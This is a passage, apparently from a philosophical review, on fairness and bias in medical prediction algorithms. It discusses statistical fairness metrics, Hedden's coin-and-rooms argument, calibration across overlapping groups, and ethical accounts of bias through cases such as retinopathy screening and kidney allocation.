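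This effect is called inframarginality. A marginal case sits right at the threshold, but error rates also depend on everyone further away. Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) traces the idea to work by Ayres in 2002 and credits Corbett-Davies and Goel with bringing it into debates about algorithms. In their view, a fair model treats marginal cases alike, so the lowest-risk person it flags should have the same risk in every group. The model at North and South uses one threshold for everyone, so it treats people with equal risk alike. Inframarginality may also explain some of the age gap in the Boston sepsis results, though the older patients also had a much higher base rate.

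The gap in error rates still needs explaining. Suppose a blood test can separate patients with an 80% risk from those with a 5% risk, and nobody at South has had it. Testing South's patients would split the 400 at 35% into 160 at 80% and 240 at 5%, and the 600 at 10% into 40 at 80% and 560 at 5%. South would then have the same risks and error rates as North. South's original scores were accurate given what the clinic knew, but the missing tests caused the whole gap.

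### Interpreting results by group

Studies of medical models often report performance separately by race, sex or age, which engineers call disaggregated evaluation. Designing such an evaluation involves many choices, and Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, warn that some of them influence the conclusions. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, consider what a performance gap between groups means when the evaluation is well designed. They assume representative data and the best possible model, whose score for each patient is the true share of patients with the same inputs who have the condition. Even this model will generally perform unequally across groups, in ways that depend on how the groups differ.

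Under covariate shift, the groups have different inputs, but the same inputs carry the same risk in every group. For example, one group might include more smokers, even though smoking is equally dangerous to everyone. The best model is then calibrated within each group, but its error rates usually differ between groups.

In label shift, the condition is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it. A model that doesn't use group membership then has equal error rates across groups but is miscalibrated. Groups 1 and 2 in the earlier table fit this pattern. Such a model would give everyone it flags the pooled risk of 240 in 410, or 59%, which is too low for Group 1 and too high for Group 2. Adding group membership would correct the risks to 67% and 47%. But if the hospital's threshold were 50%, the model would flag nobody in Group 2, and sensitivity there would fall from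 80% to zero.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to find out what explains a gap in a model's performance between groups. An analyst picks a variable that might explain the gap, such as the mix of inputs, and reweights the whole population to match the group in question on that variable. The analyst then subtracts the model's performance in the reweighted population from its performance in the group. A result near zero means that the variable explains the gap. If the model doesn't use group membership and a difference remains after matching the inputs, people with the same inputs have different risks in different groups, so the inputs are missing something relevant.

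They tried this on US census survey data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. The inputs explained more of the differences in performance for predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 than for predicting enrolment in public health insurance. Adding people's race or ethnicity to the inputs also improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group.

Under covariate shift, a poor model that ignores group membership passes the method's check as easily as a good one, because it makes the same predictions for everyone with the same inputs. The method also can't correct unrepresentative data. If a person's chance of being in the records depends on both their group and their health, a model can be calibrated for every group in the records but miscalibrated in the population. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the method alongside ordinary group results, with explicit assumptions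 about how the data arose.

They also assume that predicting as accurately as possible for each group is consistent with fairness, but caution against taking this for granted. A hospital that learns smoking explains a gap between groups still doesn't know whether the gap is acceptable. If one group smokes more because tobacco companies targeted its neighbourhoods, some people will see the difference in smoking as part of the unfairness.

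### People, coins and rooms

Hedden argues that most fairness metrics aren't requirements of fairness. He considers eleven criteria, including all the metrics defined above except counterfactual fairness, which isn't a purely statistical comparison. By unfairness he means unfairness to individuals because of their group membership, and he is mainly concerned with predictions rather than the decisions people base on them.

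His argument depends on an imaginary case. Each person receives a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People then go at random to Room A or Room B. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It reports the number on each label as the risk score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5.

In Room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In Room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden supposes that the coins land heads in exactly the proportions on their labels, so each room gets ten heads.

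| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to be heads | 60% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, a perfectly fair algorithm can't violate it.
2. The algorithm that reads the labels is perfectly fair.
3. It violates ten of the eleven criteria, all except calibration within groups.
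4. Therefore none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Hedden supports it by pointing out that the algorithm doesn't take rooms into account, that the label is clearly the right thing to look at, and that the label isn't a stand-in for the room. No other method could be expected to predict better. The trouble comes from inframarginality, since Room B has more coins with close to even odds, and not from the base rates, which are equal.

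Hedden argues that the algorithm would not treat anyone unfairly because of their room even if its predictions carried rewards and penalties. This is a reply to the possible objection that nothing is at stake in guessing coin tosses.

He also gives a simpler argument against demographic parity. A predictor that is always right will flag a larger share of the group where the condition is more common, so it violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. It presumably isn't unfair for that reason alone.

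The coin case can't violate calibration within groups, because a coin labelled 0.75 has a 75% chance of landing heads in either room. The case therefore doesn't rule out calibration as a requirement of fairness, but it doesn't show that fairness requires it either, so Hedden offers a separate reason. If the same score meant different risks for different groups, using it would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He concludes only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary, and thinks it probably isn't sufficient.

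Under this conclusion, the other metrics can still serve as evidence. A gap in error rates might show that a model relies on group membership or on a proxy for it. Hedden also accepts that people can use a fair algorithm in unjust ways, and thinks it may then be better to change the decisions or the social conditions behind them than to change the predictions.

### Are people like coins?

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) objects that the coin case resembles very few real predictions. Tossing a coin many times shows its chance of landing heads, but a person lives the next ten years only once, so a model has to estimate their chance of dying of cancer in that time from other people who seem similar. Judging someone by data about others may conflict with a right to be treated as an individual. The paper argues that such predictions may have to meet further conditions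 to be fair, possibly including equalized odds. The coin case can't rule this out because it doesn't involve judging an individual by data about others.

A second version of the case in Hedden's paper partly answers this. It replaces the coins with any human behaviour and any features, and assumes that the algorithm's risk estimate is right for each individual. If people then go to rooms at random, the metrics can still fail, even though the algorithm isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. This version covers models trained on other people, but in practice nobody can check that a model's estimate matches each person's true risk, as the missing blood test at South illustrates. The objection by Viganò and colleagues is therefore a good reason not to apply Hedden's conclusion directly to medicine, though it doesn't establish that any particular metric is necessary.

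Other critics object to comparing social groups to rooms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be made more accurate for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for an advantaged one. They think past injustice can give us reasons to care about a gap in accuracy between social groups that wouldn't matter between two rooms. Grant describes "evidentiary unfairness", in which disadvantaged people who are good risks have fewer ways to show it. A reliable borrower in a poor neighbourhood, for example, may look just like an unreliable one in the lender's data.

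Hedden anticipated part of this. He grants that room membership has no history of oppression and doesn't shape anyone's prospects, but replies that a single counterexample shows that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. That seems right for the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. Critics can still make the narrower claim that fairness requires equal error rates between groups with a history of unequal treatment, which the coin case doesn't test. They would then have to explain why the remedy should be equal error rates, when better data for the disadvantaged group might address the injustice more directly.

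Beigang instead applies the metrics only to matched people, who are alike in everything except group membership. He argues that equalized odds and equal predictive value no longer conflict when the matching is suitable. But matching assumes that one can separate race or sex from the traits that go with it, a disputed assumption that is also a problem for counterfactual fairness.

### What a calibrated score means for one person

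Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups at once, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not for others.

Hu imagines an algorithm that gives equal numbers of people in eight groups a score of 8, which corresponds to an 80% risk. The table shows how many of them actually have the outcome.

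| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since the average risk is 80% for Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. It isn't calibrated by sex, since the average risk is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a risk of 80% based on her race, 67.5% based on her sex, and 70% based on her race, sex and age together. Calibration by race doesn't show which figure a decision-maker should use.

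Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu argues that developers cannot avoid it by calibrating an imperfect model for every group, because one can always define a group made up of the people the model gets wrong. Multicalibration, which calibrates a model for many overlapping groups at once, may improve its predictions. Hu replies that the model will still be miscalibrated for some groups, so a score is not guaranteed to mean the same thing for any two people.

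A defender of calibration could say that it was only meant to protect certain groups, such as those defined by race or sex, and Eva accepts that these are the groups we are likely to care about. This is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that a calibrated score can be taken at face value for each patient. Hu's argument also doesn't show that miscalibration is harmless. A doctor who learned that a score of 80% meant 67.5% for women would have good reason to want it corrected.

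Miscalibration may not always be unfair. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* compares algorithms with hiring and argues that we don't regard a lack of calibration in hiring as proof of unfair bias. If the same is true of algorithms, developers could sometimes be justified in adjusting scores to reduce a gap in false positive rates, even if this makes the scores less well calibrated.

Scores can also be calibrated without helping anyone. If a hospital gave everyone in Group 2 a score of 10%, the group's base rate, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 30% the hospital would miss all 100 people in the group who have the condition. In a talk abstract published as *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two talks at Columbia next week)*, Goel writes that calibration provides "little guarantee that decisions are equitable". He adds that requiring equal error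 rates can harm the groups it was meant to protect, and that it is often better to treat people of similar risk alike, using the most accurate estimates available.

### Which groups, which errors and why equality

Anyone who uses a fairness metric has to decide which groups to compare. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 65% for older women and younger men, and 95% for younger women and older men, with the same number of cases in each group. Sensitivity is then 80% for women, for men, for older patients and for younger ones, so a report by sex and by age separately would show no gap. Checking every subgroup wouldn't solve this, because many would be too small for reliable estimates and a long enough search will always find some group for which the model works badly.

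How much each kind of error matters depends on how the prediction is used. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, distinguish decisions in which everyone would prefer the same prediction from those in which patients want an accurate one. When a hospital rations places in a care programme, each patient would benefit from a high score, and their claims compete. When a doctor and patient are weighing the benefits and harms of a drug, a score that is too high or too low could lead them to the wrong choice. Paulus and Kent think fairness metrics matter mainly when patients' claims compete, although faulty data can make predictions worse for one group in either setting.

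The most important type of error to compare between groups differs even among hospital alerts. For sepsis warnings, Roy and colleagues would compare missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms, because delayed treatment can be fatal. When a model predicts death in intensive care, a falsely high score could lead to premature conversations with the family about the aims of treatment. A hospital that compared only missed cases would overlook this harm.

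The formulas also set equality as the goal but include no justification for it. A sepsis model that misses 60% of cases in every group satisfies equal sensitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Feinberg's distinction between what people are due in comparison with others and what they are due regardless of how others fare. A patient whose sepsis went unnoticed because the model was poor may have been denied decent care, even if the model missed cases at the same rate in every group.

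## Bias as a moral wrong

An ethicist who calls a disparity between groups "bias" also claims that using the model treats some people worse, or leaves them worse off, in a way that needs a justification and doesn't have one. This claim can be false even when the disparity is measured correctly. A programme that invites women but not men for mammograms treats the sexes differently, but with good reason, because breast cancer is far more common in women.

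Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, point out that it would be odd to call an algorithm objectionably biased and then deny that anyone has to do anything about it, whether by improving it, compensating the people it failed, or limiting its use. Their starting definition is that an algorithm is biased in the moral sense if it is more accurate for some groups than for others, using it on everyone would be wrong in at least one respect, and the difference in accuracy is what makes it wrong. An act that is wrong in one respect (philosophers say "pro tanto wrong") can still be right on balance, as when someone breaks a promise to save a life.

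This definition may be too narrow, because it makes unequal accuracy a condition of bias. Muralidharan and colleagues themselves describe a bank whose algorithm refuses more loans to members of an ethnic minority. Income, assets, education and credit history fully explain the difference, but members of the minority do worse on these measures because of discrimination at school, at work and in housing. Some people would call the algorithm biased because it adds to racial inequality in wealth, while others would not, because it correctly predicts who will repay. If it is equally accurate for both groups, the definition excludes the first view without a moral argument. The definition also implies that there is no bias at the clinic that double-books patients who live far from a bus route, because the clinic's predictions are accurate in every neighbourhood. It seems better to allow that a system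 can be wrong in this moral sense because of its effects as well as its errors.

Whether a justification is missing depends on the moral standard applied. Ethicists have mainly appealed to the avoidance of wrongful discrimination, just distribution, fair procedure and respect for persons. A system can meet one of these standards while failing another.

### Wrongful discrimination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* defines discriminating against someone as disadvantaging them because of a trait they have. This generic definition has no moral content, so philosophers need a separate account of when discrimination is wrong. Some say it is wrong because it harms the victim or a group that is already badly off. Others say it is wrong because it is disrespectful, meaning that it fails to give the victim's interests the weight they deserve.

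An imaginary case shows how the two accounts differ. An employer fires a woman because he dislikes women. She soon finds a better-paid job and never learns his reason, and women in general are no worse off. Many people still think he wronged her, which is hard to explain by harm alone.

A pulse oximeter, like any algorithm, has no attitude towards anyone, but a reading that is too high can delay a patient's treatment. Anyone who thinks discrimination is wrong because it causes harm can object to this directly, while someone who thinks it is wrong because it is disrespectful has to look at the people who made or chose the device. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson holds a version of the second view, in which respecting people includes trying to find out what their interests are. A manufacturer that tested its oximeter only on light-skinned volunteers, because they were easier to recruit, could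 fail this standard without any hostility. A manufacturer that tested widely and found no error would probably meet it, even if its device later harmed just as many patients. Patient outcomes would be the main evidence for a charge based on harm, but a charge based on disrespect would also need evidence about how people made their decisions.

Many complaints about algorithms concern indirect discrimination, in which a rule doesn't mention a trait but disadvantages people who have it. For example, an employer might hire only people who finished high school, in a place where Black people are less likely than white people to have done so. Whether this fits the generic definition depends on what "because of" means. The rule can be discriminatory if the phrase refers to whatever explains the disadvantage, but not if it refers to the employer's reasons.

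Accounts based on harm also have trouble with responsibility. If the wrong consists in adding to a pattern of disadvantage, one hospital's contribution may be too small to make a difference, and correcting the pattern may be the state's job. In *Wrongful Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2025) considers whether harm, disrespect or unequal social relations explain what makes discrimination wrong. Each explains algorithmic discrimination less well than it explains some standard cases of direct discrimination, and he doubts that any single account will cover every case. It is therefore doubtful that discrimination should be the only test of moral bias.

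### Health inequity

Public health researchers usually begin with who is ill and who gets care, and ask about motives later, if at all. Their main moral term is health inequity. The best-known definition comes from Margaret Whitehead's 1990 paper for the World Health Organization's European office, which defines it as a difference in health that is both avoidable and unfair. The difference in health between older and younger people isn't an inequity, because it is largely due to ageing.

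Whitehead and Dahlgren's revised account, in *Concepts and principles for tackling social inequities in health* (2006), describes health inequities as systematic, produced by social processes that people could change, and unfair. One of their examples is Glasgow, where a baby born in the most disadvantaged neighbourhood could expect to live 10 years less than one born in the most affluent. They argue that all systematic differences in health between socioeconomic groups within a country are unfair, so there is no need to separate fair differences from unfair ones. In their view, these differences have no biological basis, and even differences in how people live result largely from their circumstances.

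That rule is plausible for rich and poor, but it can't simply be applied to clinical algorithms, which often perform differently by age, sex or ethnicity. Biology may explain part of these gaps. Whether the developers of the sepsis model tested in Boston could have narrowed its gap between older and younger patients is a technical question. Even if they could have, someone would still have to argue that leaving it was unfair.

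The word "inequality" is also ambiguous, much as "bias" is. Whitehead and Dahlgren note that many public health researchers use it to mean "inequity", and that some European languages have only one word for both. If an engineer reports an inequality in a model's performance and means only a measured difference, a public health official may take it as an accusation.

Whitehead and Dahlgren want societies to reduce inequities by levelling up, which means raising everyone's health to that of the most advantaged. The aim is attractive, but it doesn't settle what to do about a tool that improves care for everyone, and more for some people than for others.

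### A screening test that helps one group more

Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, can lead to blindness. In many screening programmes, trained graders examine photographs of the retina and refer patients with serious damage to a specialist. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine graders who detect 90% of the cases that need referral, and an algorithm, adapted from a real one, that detects 97% among members of an ethnic group they call M and 100% among everyone else.

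Suppose 1,000 people in group M and 1,000 people outside it have damage that needs referral. The graders miss 100 in each group. The algorithm misses 30 in M and none outside it. Both groups do better with the algorithm, but it creates a gap between them.

Theories of distributive justice disagree about this gap:

- Strict egalitarians think that any inequality is wrong, whatever people gain from it.
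- Moderate egalitarians think that inequality is always wrong in one respect, but that large enough benefits can outweigh it.
- Prioritarians care about how badly off people are and not about the gap itself. A benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it.
- Sufficientarians give this extra weight only to people who are below some threshold of having enough.
- Libertarians think that a distribution is unjust only if it came about through force, coercion, theft or deception.

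Now suppose the algorithm's sensitivity in M is 89% instead of 97%. The table shows what each theory implies about using the algorithm for everyone.

| | 97% in M, 100% outside | 89% in M, 100% outside |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarianism | Wrong | Wrong |
| Moderate egalitarianism | Wrong in one respect, acceptable overall | Wrong in at least one respect |
| Prioritarianism | Acceptable, since the worse-off group gains | Wrong, since the worse-off group loses |
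| Sufficientarianism | No objection, since 97% is plausibly enough | Wrong, since care in M is no longer good enough |
| Libertarianism | No objection, since nobody used force or deception | Wrong, since patients in M are misled about their care |

In the first version, strict egalitarians have to prefer the graders to the algorithm, even though the graders do worse for both groups. This leaves them open to the levelling-down objection. Moderate egalitarians can accept the algorithm, but they think its developers have a duty to keep working to narrow the gap after hospitals start using it. Prioritarians may agree that this work should continue, because it could still benefit patients in M.

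The last three verdicts change because 89% is below the 90% that the graders already achieve. Muralidharan and colleagues treat that 90% as the standard of care, the level below which other doctors would consider a doctor negligent. Sufficientarians can use this as their threshold. Libertarians can argue that patients legitimately expect at least this standard, so giving them less without telling them is a form of deception.

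These verdicts depend on the level of care in M, not on the size of the gap. If the algorithm detected 91% of cases in M and 100% outside it, the gap would be nine percentage points, but a sufficientarian with a threshold of 90% would have no complaint. If it detected 89% in both groups, there would be no gap, but both groups would have a complaint about poor care.

The threshold can also change. If most hospitals adopted an algorithm that detected at least 97% of cases in every group, doctors would presumably come to expect that level, and a tool with a sensitivity of 91% would then be substandard.

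The libertarian verdict is the least secure. If a hospital told patients in M about the 89% figure and they agreed to the test anyway, it would be hard to call this deception. Muralidharan and colleagues also argue, without relying on deception, that doctors have a duty to promote the interests of each of their patients. The first verdict could also change if taxes paid for the screening. Many libertarians regard taxation for welfare as an unjust taking, and Muralidharan and colleagues think these libertarians would have to object to any inequality in how the state hands out the proceeds.

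The agreement about the 89% version also depends on the hospital's other options. Suppose M makes up a fifth of 1,000 patients who need referral. The graders would find 900 of them and the algorithm 978. If these were the only options, a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, would choose the algorithm. So would most prioritarians, because M would lose two detected cases while the others gained 80, and only a very strong priority for M would change their choice. But the hospital could keep the graders for M and use the algorithm for everyone else. That would find 980 cases and leave nobody worse off than before, so utilitarians and prioritarians would both prefer it to using the algorithm for everyone.

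Because reasonable people can disagree about the 97% version, Muralidharan and colleagues think officials and campaigners shouldn't call it biased.

### Inequality that began elsewhere

In another version of the case, at least 20% of people with diabetes belong to M, and they probably develop retinopathy more often than others. Yet they make up only 7.3% of the patients graders refer. Discrimination by employers has pushed many of them into insecure gig work, so they can't afford to take time off for screening. Past injustice has also left them with less education and less knowledge of preventive care.

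The hospital now introduces the algorithm, which has a sensitivity of 97% for members of M and 100% for other patients. It refers about 79 members of M and 1,030 other patients, up from the graders' 73 and 927. More members of M see a specialist, but their share of referrals falls from 7.3% to 7.1%.

The low share of referrals looks like a clear health inequity, and the algorithm makes it slightly worse, but the hospital does not necessarily do wrong by using the algorithm. The philosophers Iris Marion Young and Sally Haslanger argue that an unjust social structure can arise from many acts that are each permissible. David Estlund thinks there must be wrongdoing somewhere in the history, but that not everyone who adds to the injustice acts wrongly. For example, if legislators segregate housing by law, a family that later sells its home at the distorted market price has probably done nothing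 wrong.

Muralidharan and colleagues apply this to the hospital. A diagnostic tool isn't meant to end workplace discrimination, and doing so may not be the job of the doctor who uses it. So on at least one reasonable view, nobody does wrong by using the algorithm. This is persuasive for the doctor, but less so for a health ministry that buys the algorithm and also decides when and where screening takes place, because it could offer screening in the evenings.

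The case also assumes that specialists can see everyone the algorithm refers. Suppose they can see only 1,000 patients and choose them at random from the longer list. They would see about 71 members of M, two fewer than before. The algorithm would find more disease in M, but fewer members of M would receive treatment, so prioritarians would lose their reason for approving of it.

### Fair procedure

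People who disagree about which distribution is just may still agree on a fair way to decide. Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed an influential version of this idea for health care, called accountability for reasonableness. Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*, sets out its four conditions for decisions that limit care. Decision-makers must publish their decisions and reasons. The reasons must be ones that fair-minded people accept as relevant. There must be a way to challenge decisions and to revise them when new evidence appears. Finally, someone must make sure the first three conditions hold.

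An algorithm can fail this standard whether or not anyone has measured a disparity. Heinrichs gives the example of NarxCare, an American system for detecting prescription drug misuse. It was meant for law enforcement, but doctors began to consult it before prescribing painkillers. Its warning signs include visits to several doctors, long journeys and payment in cash, and it isn't publicly known whether its designers chose these signs or the system learned them from data. A rural patient who has to travel far to see a specialist could look like a drug abuser, and would find it hard to challenge a judgement whose basis is unknown.

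The condition about relevant reasons has attracted the most criticism. Alex Friedman objects that reasonable people disagree about which reasons are relevant. For example, whether a patient's age should affect access to treatment depends on whether one thinks lives, years of life, or chances of living a full life should count equally. Even people who agreed on the reasons could disagree about how much weight each should have.

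Heinrichs adds an objection from research on algorithms, that leaving a trait out of the reasons for a decision doesn't keep it from affecting the results. His main example is an older US policy for allocating donated kidneys. To gain as many years of healthy life as possible from each organ, the policy gave kidneys to patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's. Most donors were white, and tissue types differ between populations, so patients of colour received fewer transplants. Race was not a criterion, and few people would call tissue matching irrelevant to a transplant.

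Heinrichs concludes that a fair procedure should include measuring how the proposed criteria would affect different groups, and that algorithms can help with this. On this view, decision-makers need to know about group disparities before they can claim to have decided fairly. He accepts that the measurement doesn't make the decision for them. A reformed kidney policy that gives less weight to matching helps more patients of colour but gains fewer healthy years per organ, and somebody still has to choose between those goals.

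### Respect for persons

Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022), in *Beyond bias and discrimination*, argue that a medical algorithm could be unfair even if it were equally accurate for every group and no group got less than its share of the benefits. They say that most writing on fairness in medical algorithms equates fairness with non-discrimination, and non-discrimination with the absence of bias, and they reject both equations.

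They object to the second step because an algorithm can reinforce a disadvantage without referring to sensitive traits. An insurer might use an algorithm that charges smokers more, or puts them lower on the list for subsidised care, on the grounds that they chose to take a risk. But in the United States smoking is especially common among people living in harsh conditions, who already have trouble getting care, so the apparently neutral input makes their position worse.

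Against the first step, Giovanola and Tiribelli argue that fairness has three components that go beyond avoiding discrimination:

- Fair equality of opportunity, from the philosopher John Rawls, requires that people's real chances don't depend on their place in society.
- The difference principle, also from Rawls, requires that the inequalities that remain work to the benefit of the worst off.
- The right to justification, from Rainer Forst, entitles people to demand adequate reasons for the arrangements they are subject to.

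The first two concern distribution, and the third concerns how people stand in relation to each other. Giovanola and Tiribelli base all three on respect. They think people deserve equal respect as persons, and also respect as particular individuals with their own aims, attachments and circumstances.

They illustrate the second side with an elderly woman who wants to join a health programme that takes applications only online. If the system ignores her age, she may not get help she needs. If it classes her as vulnerable because of her age, it may misjudge someone who can apply without help. They propose that systems should use traits such as age, sex and race to identify people who might want extra support, but generally provide it only when the person asks. Patients should also learn what profile the system has given them and why, so that they can contest it. This doesn't require publishing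 the whole algorithm. But they think policymakers should prohibit a system if a patient's request for justification can't be met.

Giovanola and Tiribelli are right that fairness requires more than the absence of bias if "bias" means statistical bias or a group disparity, because an accurate system can still refuse people care without giving a reason. But if "bias" means moral bias, any unfairness in the system's outputs or effects already counts as bias, and much of the disagreement is about what the word means.

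Their positive proposal is more open to dispute. Some philosophers think that principles of justice like those of Rawls apply only to a society's major institutions. A national health service might be one of these, but a single screening tool probably isn't. The prohibition could also harm patients. If nobody could explain how the retinopathy algorithm reads a photograph, it would be banned, and detection in M would fall from 97% to 90%. Giovanola and Tiribelli ask only for an adequate explanation, so it might be enough to tell patients what the test found, how often it is wrong and how to get a second opinion. Their account doesn't fully settle whether this would give patients the reasons they are owed.

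### When accuracy is the moral standard

Paulus and Kent call a prediction polar when patients would want a favourable score whether or not it was accurate, as they do when a hospital rations care. The favourable score can also be a low one, as it is for a patient whom doctors might quarantine or commit to a psychiatric hospital. A prediction is non-polar when patient and doctor both want an accurate estimate, as in a decision about taking a drug.

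They limit questions of fairness to polar predictions because they think justice is about settling conflicting claims. For non-polar predictions, in their view, an unbiased model is enough. They use "bias" to mean faults in the data, design or sampling that make a model work less well for some group.

This affects whether a model should use race. When race predicts an outcome in ways that other inputs don't capture, Paulus and Kent favour including it in non-polar predictions. Leaving it out makes the predictions worse for everyone, and often especially for minorities, because the model then mostly reflects the majority. Paulus and Kent think using race to ration a scarce treatment raises much more serious ethical problems. Giovanola and Tiribelli would presumably allow the use of race in some of these cases too, to find people who are owed extra help.

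The distinction applies to the uses of a model rather than to the model itself. Paulus and Kent give the example of estimated kidney function, which doctors use both to set drug doses and to prioritise patients for transplants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar point about the COMPAS score. A mistakenly high score seems unfair to a defendant if it leads to jail, but not if it leads to an offer of helpful services.

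For non-polar decisions, there is a good case that accuracy is itself the moral standard. A doctor owes each patient her best judgement. If she knows that a model's estimates are too low for people like her patient and relies on them anyway, she wrongs that patient, so the statistical bias is also a moral one. Recognising this wrong doesn't require comparing the patient with anyone else.

But the model has to be accurate about the outcome that matters for the decision. Doctors may use models that predict deaths in intensive care to judge whether further treatment is futile. Paulus and Kent point out that some hospitals treat such patients less aggressively or provide poorer care, so more of them die. A model trained on records from many hospitals could then assign higher risks to the kinds of patient those hospitals see. Doctors might withdraw treatment from similar patients earlier, more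 of them would die, and the new records would appear to confirm the predictions. The model could accurately predict deaths under the care patients received, but the doctor needs to know who would survive with good care.

Patients can also compete at an earlier stage, when someone decides whose data to collect. The Framingham Heart Study, which produced an influential score for the risk of heart disease, recruited from a racially homogeneous town in Massachusetts. The score led to overtreatment of some ethnic minorities and undertreatment of others. No patient gained from an inaccurate score, so these were non-polar predictions in Paulus and Kent's sense. But research money is limited, and studying one population more closely can mean studying another less. A doctor may owe her patient only accuracy, but the people who fund and build models also have to decide who gets accurate predictions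 first, which is a question of fair distribution.

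## Whether one definition can cover both uses

Several philosophers have looked for a definition of bias that covers both an oximeter that reads too high and a hospital that gives one group worse care for no good reason. The oximeter's reading departs from the true blood oxygen level, and the hospital's care departs from a principle of fair treatment. A shared definition could help an engineer and an ethicist see where they disagree, provided it isn't so broad that almost any fault counts as bias.

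Two earlier cases can test whether one definition covers both uses. In the first, a ward estimates its infection rate by averaging the raw rate with a fixed 15%. The estimate is statistically biased but more accurate than the raw rate when staff have observed only a few patients, and it harms nobody if the hospital makes no decisions with it. In the second, a clinic accurately predicts who will miss an appointment and double-books people who live far from a bus route, so they wait longest. This distribution of waiting is assumed here to be unjust.

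### Deviation from a standard

Danks and London's *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* uses "bias" in an older, neutral sense to mean deviation from any standard, whether statistical, moral, legal, social or psychological. It cites US figures in which women held 7.8% of jobs in aerospace engineering and 97% in speech and language pathology. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on why the numbers are so uneven and on what a just distribution of jobs would look like, which the percentages don't show.

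They also list five sources of bias:

- **Training data.** The data differ from the population or the norm that matters, as when a self-driving car learns only from Pittsburgh and then drives all over the United States.
- **Focus.** The model uses information that it shouldn't, or ignores information that would make it more accurate. If the law forbids an informative input, developers have to choose between a legal bias and a statistical one.
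- **Processing.** The algorithm itself departs from neutrality, often on purpose, as when developers pick a biased estimator to reduce variance.
- **Transfer context.** Someone uses the model outside the setting it was made for. A rural clinic might adopt a system from a research hospital that assumes the hospital's resources.
- **Interpretation.** A person or another program misreads the output. A clinician who took an Epic sepsis score of 25 to mean a 25% chance of sepsis would make this mistake.

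Any of these can produce harmless or harmful bias, and developers can sometimes use one bias to cancel another. Danks and London give the example of a model that will help allocate health care. If current practice is unjust, the model's developers might deliberately introduce statistical bias by training it on data that show the distribution they think ought to exist, so that the model could be morally unbiased.

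Suppose doctors have referred 20% of patients in one district to a specialist and 10% in another, although patients in both are equally ill. A model trained to predict referrals would reproduce the gap. If the developers altered the records to show 20% in both districts, the model would overestimate how often doctors in the second district refer patients, but its recommendations would treat the districts equally.

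Whether the two standards conflict depends on what the model is meant to predict. If the developers wanted to predict who needs a specialist, the recorded referrals were a poor proxy, and altering them reduces the statistical bias too. But altering data can also cause harm. If poverty had made people in the second district sicker, and the developers altered the data to show a just world in which both districts were equally healthy, the model would send too little care to the people who needed it most.

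Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, refine the definition of algorithmic bias to a systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact, relative to some norm. "Systematic" excludes one-off mistakes, and "impact" clearly covers the waiting times at the clinic. Their main example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. If it measures success by first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties in that year, using the predictions for admissions could hurt those students, while using them to decide who gets extra support could help. The code would be the same in both cases, so assessing bias has to include how the university uses the predictions.

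Fazelpour and Danks also reject the idea that an algorithm is a neutral tool and that only its use can be morally criticised. Developers train a model to do well on some measure, and choosing the measure means deciding which mistakes matter most. Fazelpour and Danks add that people with different values can sometimes agree on a policy, but different values almost always lead to different algorithms, because even a small change in priorities changes what the training optimises. This is probably true of the formulas themselves, though two slightly different formulas may still flag the same patients.

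Under this approach, a charge of bias is incomplete until the speaker names a standard. Danks and London call a charge without one "uninformative". Someone who thinks every life on the road counts equally would call a self-driving car biased if it puts its passengers first, while someone who thinks passengers may come first would not. The definition clarifies this disagreement but doesn't help resolve it.

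The definition may also be too broad. Waters and Honenberger (2024) object in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* that every crime would count as a bias because it deviates from the law, and so would the performance of an athlete who wasn't good enough to make the team. Requiring the deviation to be systematic would exclude a single crime, but a habitual burglar's crimes would still count as bias.

### Norms, assumptions and symmetries

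In *Bias*, Kelly proposes a stricter account, in which bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A genuine norm is one that really holds, not just one that somebody applies. If any standard will do, Northpointe and ProPublica were both right about the COMPAS score, each by its own measure. On Kelly's account, they still had to argue about whether courts owe defendants equal false positive rates.

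The account also explains why people seldom think they are biased. Johnson (2024) points out in *Varieties of Bias* that people judge themselves and others by their own norms, so they tend to find bias in those whose norms differ.

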